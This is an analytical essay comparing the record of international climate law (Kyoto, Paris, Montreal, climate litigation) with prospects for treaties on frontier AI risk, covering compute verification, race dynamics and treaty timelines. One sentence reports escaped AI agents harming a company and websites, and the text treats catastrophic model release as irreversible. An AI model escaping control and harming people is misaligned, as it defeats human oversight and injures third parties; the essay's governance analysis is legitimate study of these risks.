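The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990. In 2025 it emitted 58.4 billion tonnes, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest annual report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year up to 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since. Emissions were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, but the difference is far too small to show that they have peaked.

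The parties to the Paris Agreement aimed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme now expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026). The pledges would reduce emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Staying below 2°C would require a cut of about 24 per cent, and the best remaining path, overshooting 1.5°C and returning to it by 2100, would require 45 per cent (UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026).

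Many governments have also been late with the pledges themselves. The Paris Agreement lets each party choose its own target but obliges it to submit a new one every five years. The targets for 2035 were due in February 2025, but only about a third of countries had announced one by the end of that September, according to Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming, says UN* (2025). By October 2026 about two thirds had. The remaining third have not met one of the agreement's few strict requirements, even though meeting it takes little more than writing a plan.

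The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it. It left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026 (Climate Resource, *One year on*, 2026). That month President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which no state has ever left. A withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives notice, so the United States remains a party to the convention until at least January 2027. Every other country that joined the Paris Agreement is still in it, according to WRI, an environmental research institute.

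The UN Environment Programme projected in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C under the pledges, and warned that the American departure would add 0.1°C. The 2026 estimate of 2.6°C presumably includes that increase.

### What Kyoto did to the states it bound

The Kyoto Protocol is the best place to look for an effect of the law, because it set binding limits for some states and none for others. The bound states were supposed to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, from 2008 to 2012. According to a UN figure, their emissions fell by 22 per cent, but much of that fall came before anyone had signed the protocol, when factories closed across the former communist countries.

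Economists have therefore tried to estimate what the bound states would have emitted without the protocol. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) used data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. A government that expects its emissions to fall anyway will accept a target more readily, so simply comparing countries with and without targets would be misleading. To address this, the study used membership of the International Criminal Court, which predicts whether a country accepted a target but has no obvious effect of its own on emissions.

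They found that a Kyoto target lowered a country's own emissions by about 7 per cent. It did not lower the country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything its people consume, including imports. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones, because bound countries made fewer carbon-heavy goods and bought more of them from countries without limits. The researchers conclude that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions. Their stand-in is clever but imperfect, since governments that support international courts may also be keener on climate policy.

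Other studies have reached similar figures for domestic emissions. Nada Maamoun estimated that ratifying countries emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have without Kyoto (Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*). Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, put the reduction at about 9 per cent, using data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020 and allowing for different ratification years. But they count ratification by all countries, including those such as Fiji that had no limit to meet, so it is hard to say that the limits produced the reduction. They also found no clear effect from the Doha Amendment, which extended Kyoto's limits to 2020.

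Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka (2020), in *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, matched states on the Annex I list with similar states off it. They found no significant difference in emissions between 1997 and 2008. Between 2005, when the protocol entered into force, and 2008, the listed states' emissions were about 12 per cent lower, but their national income was also about 7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The second comparison covers only 52 countries and ends in the year of the financial crisis, so neither estimate deserves much weight.

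The most damaging study, *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2015), argues that the estimates of 7 to 10 per cent are spurious. Such estimates mostly compare changes in bound and unbound countries, which works only if emissions in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Kyoto. But emissions in developing countries were already growing much faster before 1997, so an economist who ignores this will attribute to Kyoto a gap that was widening anyway.

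Almer and Winkler compared each of 15 Western countries that had binding Kyoto targets with a weighted mixture of unbound countries or American states whose emissions had followed the same path before the protocol. If Kyoto worked, each country's emissions should then have fallen below those of its comparison mixture. None did so significantly and persistently, whether the analysis counted from 1997, ratification or the protocol's entry into force. The same method did detect the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland, so it can find a large shock. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, is slightly softer and reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

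Almer and Winkler's criticism of the simpler comparisons is convincing, but their method needs a close match for each country and could easily miss a cut of a few per cent. Kyoto probably reduced emissions in the states it bound by between zero and 10 per cent. Its effect on global emissions was smaller and may have been zero.

### Do treaties of this kind usually work?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues asked the same question about treaties in general in a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman describes the work in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their parties intended. Treaties on the environment,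 human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

The team also compared four features that drafters can choose: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, among treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement through real penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. They advise governments that a new treaty without such penalties is unlikely to be worth the effort.

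This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence allows. States accept penalties most readily in treaties they already intend to obey, so enforcement may be a sign of commitment as well as a cause of it. The review also has the same weaknesses as the studies it combines, and the dispute over Kyoto shows how much the results can depend on the method. Some treaties may work very well even in a field where the overall finding is "no measurable effect". There are 250,000 treaties in existence, and most have never been the subject of any such study, though journalists sometimes say the review analyzed them all.

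Kyoto still fits the finding on enforcement. A state that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and it left a year later without incurring a penalty.

The review also found that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because the text gets weaker as more governments have to agree to it. Studies that measured effects from signature found larger ones than studies that measured from ratification, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman takes this to mean that treaties work mainly by changing what governments expect of each other. If so, a declaration of common concern might also change those expectations to some extent, but the review covers only treaties and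 so cannot show whether it does.

### Why rising emissions do not settle the question

A law can reduce emissions while total emissions rise. If the estimate of 7 per cent is right, the protocol saved about 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, since the bound states produced a little over a quarter of the total in 2007. Between 2002 and 2007 world emissions grew by more than 3 per cent a year on average, mostly because of China and other countries that Kyoto deliberately left without limits. Seven or eight months of that growth would have offset the whole saving, even with no leakage through trade.

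The pattern since Paris is similar. Over the past decade 63 countries reduced their emissions, by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Anyone who looked only at the total would not know that the first group existed. (Their reductions don't prove that the law worked, either. Some of those countries simply had bad years.)

Comparisons between countries miss some of Kyoto's effects. Almer and Winkler admit that their method would not detect anything the protocol did to every country alike, such as making people take the problem more seriously, and that measuring this would require a twin Earth without the protocol. Comparisons also miss emissions cuts that a country's exports make possible elsewhere. If a German turbine replaces coal in Morocco, for example, the cut is counted as Morocco's. Tran (2020), in *International Environmental Agreement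 and Trade in Environmental Goods*, found that after the protocol entered into force, countries with Kyoto targets increased their exports of goods that prevent or repair environmental damage by 31 to 32 per cent.

### The fall in projected warming

The best evidence for climate law is that forecasts of warming have fallen. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that compares governments' policies with the Paris goals, calculated in 2015 that existing policies would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. Ten years later it put the figure at about 2.6°C. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* concludes that "the Paris Agreement works".

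A statistical model based on past trends gives a smaller improvement. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* reports that the model's central projection of warming fell from 2.8°C before the agreement to 2.4°C, and the chance of more than 3°C fell from 26 to 9 per cent. Much of the difference arises because the tracker's projection in 2015 was far higher than the model's. Either way, the improvement is real and matters a great deal, because the worst damage comes at the top of the range.

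The effect of the Paris Agreement is hard to isolate because solar panels also became much cheaper in the ten years that followed. In 2015 the International Energy Agency expected the world to add 34 gigawatts of solar power and 40 to 45 of wind each year, but in 2024 the world added 673 gigawatts of the two together, according to ECIU's *Ten years post-Paris*. E&E News' *The Paris Agreement at 10* attributes the falling cost of panels and batteries overwhelmingly to China, which had industrial and strategic reasons to build them and might well have done so without any agreement.

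National policy is another possible explanation. The UN Environment Programme finds that climate policies reduce emissions, but a government may adopt them because of smog, fuel imports or domestic voters rather than international law. These explanations are hard to separate, however. Germany was working towards a Kyoto target when it began making generous payments for solar power on a large scale in 2000, and those payments helped create the market in which Chinese factories grew. Climate law may therefore have helped make solar power cheap.

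WRI credits the five-year cycle of pledges with most of the improvement in the warming outlook. If pledges were driving the improvement, a new round should have produced more of it, but the UN Environment Programme concluded that the new round had hardly changed its forecast. Climate Action Tracker's *little change in warming outlook now for four years* likewise found that by November 2025 the outlook had barely moved in four years, and that the latest improvement of 0.1°C under current policies came largely from a change of method.

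Nobody can observe how the decade would have gone without the agreement, so for *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* the OECD asked policymakers and other climate experts to imagine a world in which governments had never adopted it. The approach is sensible, but many of the people who know enough to answer have spent their careers on the agreement and are unlikely to be neutral about it. Paris probably deserves part of the credit for the fall of 0.4 to 1°C, but no study has shown how much.

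### Biodiversity and ozone

Regimes with the "common concern" label have done worse than regimes without it, as one would expect if the label were responsible for weak results. However, there are only a few cases to compare.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which calls conservation a common concern, adopted 20 targets in 2010 to meet by 2020. According to the convention's own review, the world fully met none of them and partly met six. The United States has never joined the convention. In 2022 the parties agreed on 23 new targets for 2030, including protecting 30 per cent of land and sea, but most parties missed the 2024 deadline for submitting national plans.

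The ozone regime is the great success of environmental law, and it does not use the phrase "common concern". According to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org, its Montreal Protocol has removed 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances from use. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

| | Climate | Biodiversity | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty uses "common concern" | Yes | Yes | No |
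| Limits | Kyoto: binding, for some states. Paris: each state chooses its own | Shared global targets, with no fixed national shares | Dates and amounts for each gas, binding on every party |
| Trade measures against outsiders | None | None | A ban on trade in the gases |
| Funding for poorer states | A general duty; rich states met their $100 billion goal two years late | Persistent shortage | A dedicated fund for the agreed extra costs |
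| Substitutes | Expensive until the 2010s, now cheap for electricity | None for most habitats | Available for most uses within a few years |
| Result | Emissions up by about half since 1990 | No 2020 target fully met | 98 per cent phased out |

Specific limits mattered because everyone could tell whether a government had kept to them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on gases it already covers, without each state having to ratify the change. Biodiversity law offers limited evidence that specific goals help. Governments came close to meeting the 2020 target for protected area, one of the few numerical goals, but made almost no progress on vaguer goals such as sustainable consumption. They still found it easier to designate protected areas than to put them where the threatened species were.

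The ozone regime's trade measures dealt with the kind of leakage that Aichele and Felbermayr found under Kyoto. A country outside the regime could not buy the gases from members, and members agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other products containing them from it. Companies therefore had nothing to gain by moving factories to non-members, and every country soon joined. Kyoto had no comparable measures, a gap the European Union has tried to fill by itself. Since January 2026, its importers of steel, cement and several other goods have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making them.

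The states that had done least to cause the problem joined because of the funding. This was especially true of China and India, which joined only after the parties had agreed to set up the fund.

The ozone problem was easier to solve than climate change from the start, so it doesn't follow that climate negotiators should have copied the Montreal Protocol. A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the ozone-depleting gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of well over $1 trillion, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore hardly needed a treaty to persuade it to act. By contrast, fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and in 1997 nothing could replace them at an affordable price.

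So strict rules and cheap substitutes arrived together, and three regimes are too few to separate their effects. They probably also reinforced each other, since a firm date for a ban gave chemical companies a reason to invest in alternatives. One later case applied much the same rules to climate. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the ozone parties agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the planet. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American firms made substitutes, and countries that stayed out faced a ban on trading the gases with members from 2033.

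The ozone rules also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that a banned gas, CFC-11, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than it should have. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and within about two years emissions had fallen back.

### What courts added, and when

For most of this period, no court told states how much they had to do about climate change. That began to change in 2019, when the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The country narrowly met that target, partly because of the pandemic. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the national climate law left too much of the burden for after 2030, and within months parliament raised the 2030 reduction target from 55 to 65 per cent.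 South Korea's Constitutional Court made a similar ruling in 2024 about the lack of targets for 2031 to 2049.

The courts in these cases relied mainly on human rights or constitutional law, but they used the climate treaties, and the science that governments had accepted in treaty meetings, to decide how much climate action was enough. International law therefore had a real but indirect effect, which a study comparing states with and without treaty targets would not attribute to it.

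Claims against companies have gone less well. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to reduce its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024, agreeing that the company had a duty to limit its emissions but finding no basis for a particular percentage. In the United States, the best-known case brought by young people against the federal government ended in 2025, after ten years, without reaching trial. The successful cases are mostly from countries whose governments were already cutting emissions.

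Judges and governments have reacted differently to the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion, which set out a stricter view of what states owe. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil. It held that a state must assess the emissions from burning oil and gas before it allows a field to produce them, although it found that Norway had not broken the law. The following month, at the climate conference in Belém, small island states wanted the outcome to refer to the opinion. Saudi Arabia and its allies refused, and the main decision did not mention it. Early in 2026 Vanuatu, which had led the campaign for the opinion, circulated a draft General Assembly resolution to follow up on it, and the United States lobbied other governments to have the draft withdrawn.

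International courts began to spell out states' legal obligations on climate change only in 2024, more than 35 years after resolution 43/53, so emissions between 1990 and 2025 are a poor test of what their rulings achieve.

### How much of this to blame on the label

The phrase "common concern" explains very little of climate law's weak record. It sets no limits, and the failures have more direct causes: fossil fuels were cheap, the largest economy stayed outside Kyoto, the fastest-growing economies had no targets under it, and countries faced no penalty for missing a target. A climate convention without the phrase would have faced the same difficulties. By the same reasoning, the phrase explains hardly any of the improvement in the forecasts since 2015.

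In the first years, the phrase did not obviously do harm by letting governments look active without committing to anything, because states adopted a convention four years after the resolution and binding limits after nine. It is harder to rule out that the phrase encouraged the wrong kind of negotiation. If a problem concerns all of humankind, it seems natural to give every state a seat and decide by consensus, and Hoffman's review suggests, though it doesn't prove, that large forums produce weaker treaties. By contrast, only about two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened, and the rest joined later on terms already set. But the climate talks would probably have included every state whatever the resolution called the problem, because Malta had taken the climate to the General Assembly before the phrase existed.

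## Whether AI would follow climate law's record

Climate law did badly largely for reasons specific to climate change, and states negotiating over frontier AI risk would start from different conditions. Some of these conditions are better than those of 1988, but two of them, military rivalry and the speed of AI development, are much worse.

### The two problems compared

AI has an advantage over climate in that fewer actors need to agree. Soon after the Bali climate conference of 2007, Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* compared several global tasks and reported that the United States and China, the two largest emitters, each caused no more than a quarter of the climate problem. By contrast, those two governments have authority over most frontier AI developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts "more diverse actors" among AI's disadvantages, but this is true only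 of the people who use AI, not yet of the companies that advance the frontier.

This advantage will shrink. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years.

Limits on AI would burden the public little at first, but they would weigh heavily on the developers and governments whose consent matters most. To cut emissions, a country has to replace the fuel in its power stations, cars and factories, and LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required* notes that leaders expect higher energy prices to hurt their competitiveness. A limit on training new frontier models would leave people the models they already use, though they would wait longer for benefits such as new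 medicines. But AI developers have no equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes to sell, and a government that paused alone might fear losing its lead permanently. These burdens make agreement on AI harder, except on light duties such as reporting incidents.

Governments can estimate each other's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from fuel statistics. They can also easily find the largest AI data centres, which need enormous amounts of electricity and cooling. But an outsider can't tell what the chips inside are doing, and a small research project may leave no visible trace.

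Scientists agree much less about AI than about climate change. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, if companies and governments carried on as usual. However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cause that. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends treating AI as a normal technology unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. This disagreement makes AI less likely to follow climate law's record, but it matters less than it might seem, because governments adopted the climate convention before the science was settled. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not expect to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or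 more, and governments adopted the convention two years later.

The order in which countries suffer harm favours action on AI more than it did on climate change. Climate change threatened low-lying islands and poor farming countries early, and they had little influence over the big emitters. The first known victims of escaped AI agents include an American company and websites in Australia and Germany. A government that supervises its developers badly endangers its own voters, so it has a selfish reason to act. Poorer countries may still suffer more from ordinary misuse, because their hospitals and banks often have weaker defences.

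The worst difference between AI and climate change is that AI has military value. No army gains an advantage from carbon dioxide itself, but a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an intelligence agency. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that past arms control succeeded only between equals, and that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. The historical claim is too strong, because the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they agreed in 1963 to stop most nuclear tests. Still, a government has little reason to bargain away a lead that it expects to become decisive.

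AI mistakes may also be harder to reverse than climate mistakes. Warming lasts for centuries, but it builds up slowly enough for governments to notice and change course. Barnett's paper rates the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to undo. It rates a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

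Irreversibility makes early restraint more valuable, but no easier to agree on. Irreversibility is also a reason to control training rather than use, since training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few.

### When one careless developer outweighs the rest

Economists distinguish global tasks by how individual efforts combine. For climate change, total emissions matter, so a tonne of carbon dioxide cut in Kenya counts as much as one cut in Texas. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country with the weakest effort. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had failed to contain it, the disease could have returned everywhere.

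Frontier AI seems to resemble smallpox in that one escaped model could harm countries whose own developers had been careful. If ten developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

If one of the ten is careless and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99⁹ × 0.80, or about 0.731. The total risk rises to about 27 per cent. The table adds some variations.

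| Case | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ten developers at 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 26.9% |
| Nine at zero, one at 20% | 20.0% |
| Nine at 2% because they are racing the careless one, one at 20% | 33.3% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 20%, with failures that coincide as much as possible | 20.0% |
| Ten at 1% in each year, over ten years | 63.4% |

Making the one careless developer as careful as the other nine would reduce the total risk by 17 percentage points, whereas eliminating all risk from those nine would reduce it by only 7.

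Small independent risks nearly add up, much as emissions do, so "weakest link" is not quite the right description. Ten risks of 1 per cent combine to almost 10 per cent. A careless developer is like a country that emits twenty times as much as each of the others. But the size of a country's economy roughly limits its emissions, while even a small company could create a very large risk. Negotiators therefore need every state that hosts a frontier developer to take part, but they can start without all 193 UN members.

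The assumptions may not hold. Developers use similar methods, so one hidden flaw might make many of their models fail together. That would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, but a common failure could be worse and harder to stop. A careful developer's models might help detect or contain a careless developer's, which would bring the total risk below the sum. Stolen or published weights would add new actors. Nobody can currently measure whether a developer's risk is 1 per cent or 20, so the figures illustrate how risks combine and are not forecasts.

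Competition is perhaps the most important way independence fails. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. Many of the model's inputs, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from a hypothetical scenario, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

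Six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow the companies by itself. If a rival's system would expose both sides to the same catastrophe, a player faces that danger whether it launches first or waits, so the danger doesn't affect its choice. This is true only if the player believes the rival will go ahead regardless, and a credible agreement could change that belief.

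### What inspectors could check

An agreement is credible only if each side can see whether the other is complying. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape outside detection. Satellites can usually spot one that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by its cooling towers or large chillers. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside.

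The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. A government trying to hide chips might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000. Sales records help detect hidden chips, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, but around a million chips could remain unaccounted for, by their estimate.

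Research is harder to check than training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that about half of the technical advances used in two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But researchers need much larger experiments to learn whether some ideas work at full scale, and those experiments are easier to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could also interview many of them.

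*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could begin these with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These could eventually provide much better evidence, but need substantial research first.

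Inspectors can fill part of the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely heavily on such visits.

Governments may refuse to allow inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the episode to argue that every increase in assurance about AI may also expose valuable secrets. The Chemical Weapons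 Convention has a similar problem in practice. Its members may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but according to Scher, none has ever done so.

Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Neither would have to stop training. This is more realistic than a cap and would reduce the chance of a surprise, but it would not prevent either country from training a dangerous model.

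A cap also gets harder to enforce over time, an effect that Gan (2026) tries to measure in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In Gan's scenario, two countries pause with one six months behind the other, and the follower then secretly resumes. Early in the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns mostly from the leader at first and has less to learn as the gap closes. But because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a secret programme started two years in would catch up in under six months. The leader would then have less time to respond and would need more monitoring to deter it.

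Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes a pause unworkable from the start. These figures depend on invented values for what each country gains, but even the longer pause is only about half the five years that the AI Futures Project proposes in Plan A.

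Cheap solar panels and batteries made it easier to limit emissions over time, so late action could make up for some of the earlier delay. But restraint in AI will become harder over time unless monitoring improves quickly.

### Treaty-making against AI forecasts

The pace of the climate negotiations would be too slow for AI if many forecasts are right. The last column below shows the timeline if the General Assembly adopted a declaration on frontier AI risk in December 2026 and states then moved at the same pace.

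| Step | Date | Time after resolution 43/53 | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention adopted | May 1992 | 3 years 5 months | May 2030 |
| Kyoto Protocol adopted | December 1997 | 9 years | December 2035 |
| Kyoto Protocol in force | February 2005 | 16 years 2 months | February 2043 |
| Paris Agreement adopted | December 2015 | 27 years | December 2053 |

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, before states would have a convention. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By then states would have adopted binding limits, but the limits would not enter into force for another three years. Patel's own forecast, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is superintelligence by 2030.

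Even the longer forecast does not justify waiting. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. On either forecast, a first treaty in 2030 would therefore have at least about a one-in-five chance of coming too late.

States can adopt treaties much faster. They adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl, and at that pace they would have an AI treaty by May 2027. But that convention required states to warn of accidents, not to restrain their activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency also already existed and had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, states had adopted no comparable treaty on AI.

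A worse shock might move them. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated quickly. Seventeen days after the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. It could impose duties on states concerning AI just as quickly, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoed them. Waiting for a disaster that might be irreversible would be reckless, but drafting a text in advance takes little effort.

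### Arms control, ozone or a small agreement

Critics of the climate analogy have a strong case, because AI has few developers, military rivalry over it is intense, and there is little time to act. Arms control, the ozone regime or a small agreement among the leading states might suit AI better.

Arms control offers the most experience with rivals who don't trust each other, but inspectors can count warheads more easily than AI models, which are files that anyone with access can copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that some authors contrast the lack of agreement about AI risk with the unified response to Hiroshima. The UN set up an atomic energy commission in January 1946, but its talks were deadlocked within three years, so that response achieved less than the contrast implies.

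An AI regime, like the ozone regime, could control a narrow supply chain. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. A few governments could therefore provide new supplies only to states that accepted inspections. But AI lacks the scientific consensus and the substitutes that helped the Montreal Protocol, and chips have many harmless uses, so states could not phase them out as they did ozone-destroying gases.

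A small agreement between the United States and China, perhaps with a few other countries, is the most practical model for binding limits. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that such a pact would need shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Kokotajlo and Erdil have different forecasts but agree that antagonising China is a mistake if a global treaty will be necessary.

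Daley notes that a real system would need help from the countries that host chips and cloud services, so two states could not do everything alone. The two might also agree on terms that suited themselves, such as keeping newcomers out while ignoring harm to people in other countries. Climate law is a poor guide to how rivals should verify compliance with a limit, but a better one to who should have a say and who should pay.

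### Whether a weak process would get in the way

A declaration might also do harm. Governments that wanted to avoid limits could point to a UN process as proof of action, and insist that nobody act until everyone agreed. The Carnegie Endowment expects binding treaties to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so such a process could take up years of diplomatic effort.

Experiments give some support to this worry. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a game in which players had to contribute enough playing chips to avert a shared catastrophe. Naming and shaming led them to pledge more, but they gave barely more than they would have without it. The game suggests that pledges achieve little by themselves, but it does not show that they prevent a stronger agreement.

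The 1963 test ban is better evidence that an agreement can weaken pressure for a stronger one. Once the nuclear powers had moved their tests underground, the public worried less about fallout, and pressure for a complete ban weakened. States did not adopt one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. But the 1963 treaty was a narrow, binding deal among leading powers, so a small agreement could equally well remove the pressure for something better.

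Broad and narrow agreements have also helped each other. The day states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting their missiles. The two countries reached their first agreements four years later. In climate law, the wording that the United States and China agreed on in 2014 made the Paris Agreement easier for all states to accept.

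For AI, a declaration could establish every state's interest in the risk, while a treaty among the AI-leading states set the limits and inspections. Neither would have to wait for the other. The drafters of a General Assembly resolution could make this explicit:

> *Invites* states in which companies develop the most capable AI systems to agree on binding and verifiable limits without waiting for a wider treaty, and *requests* them to report to the General Assembly each year on their progress and on the protection of other states.

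The invitation would take away a reluctant government's excuse that the UN had to finish first. The annual report would make it harder for the leading states to strike a deal that protected only themselves. Neither the invitation nor the report would bind those states, so their own treaty would still need penalties, inspections and a deadline for reviewing whether the limits were still adequate.
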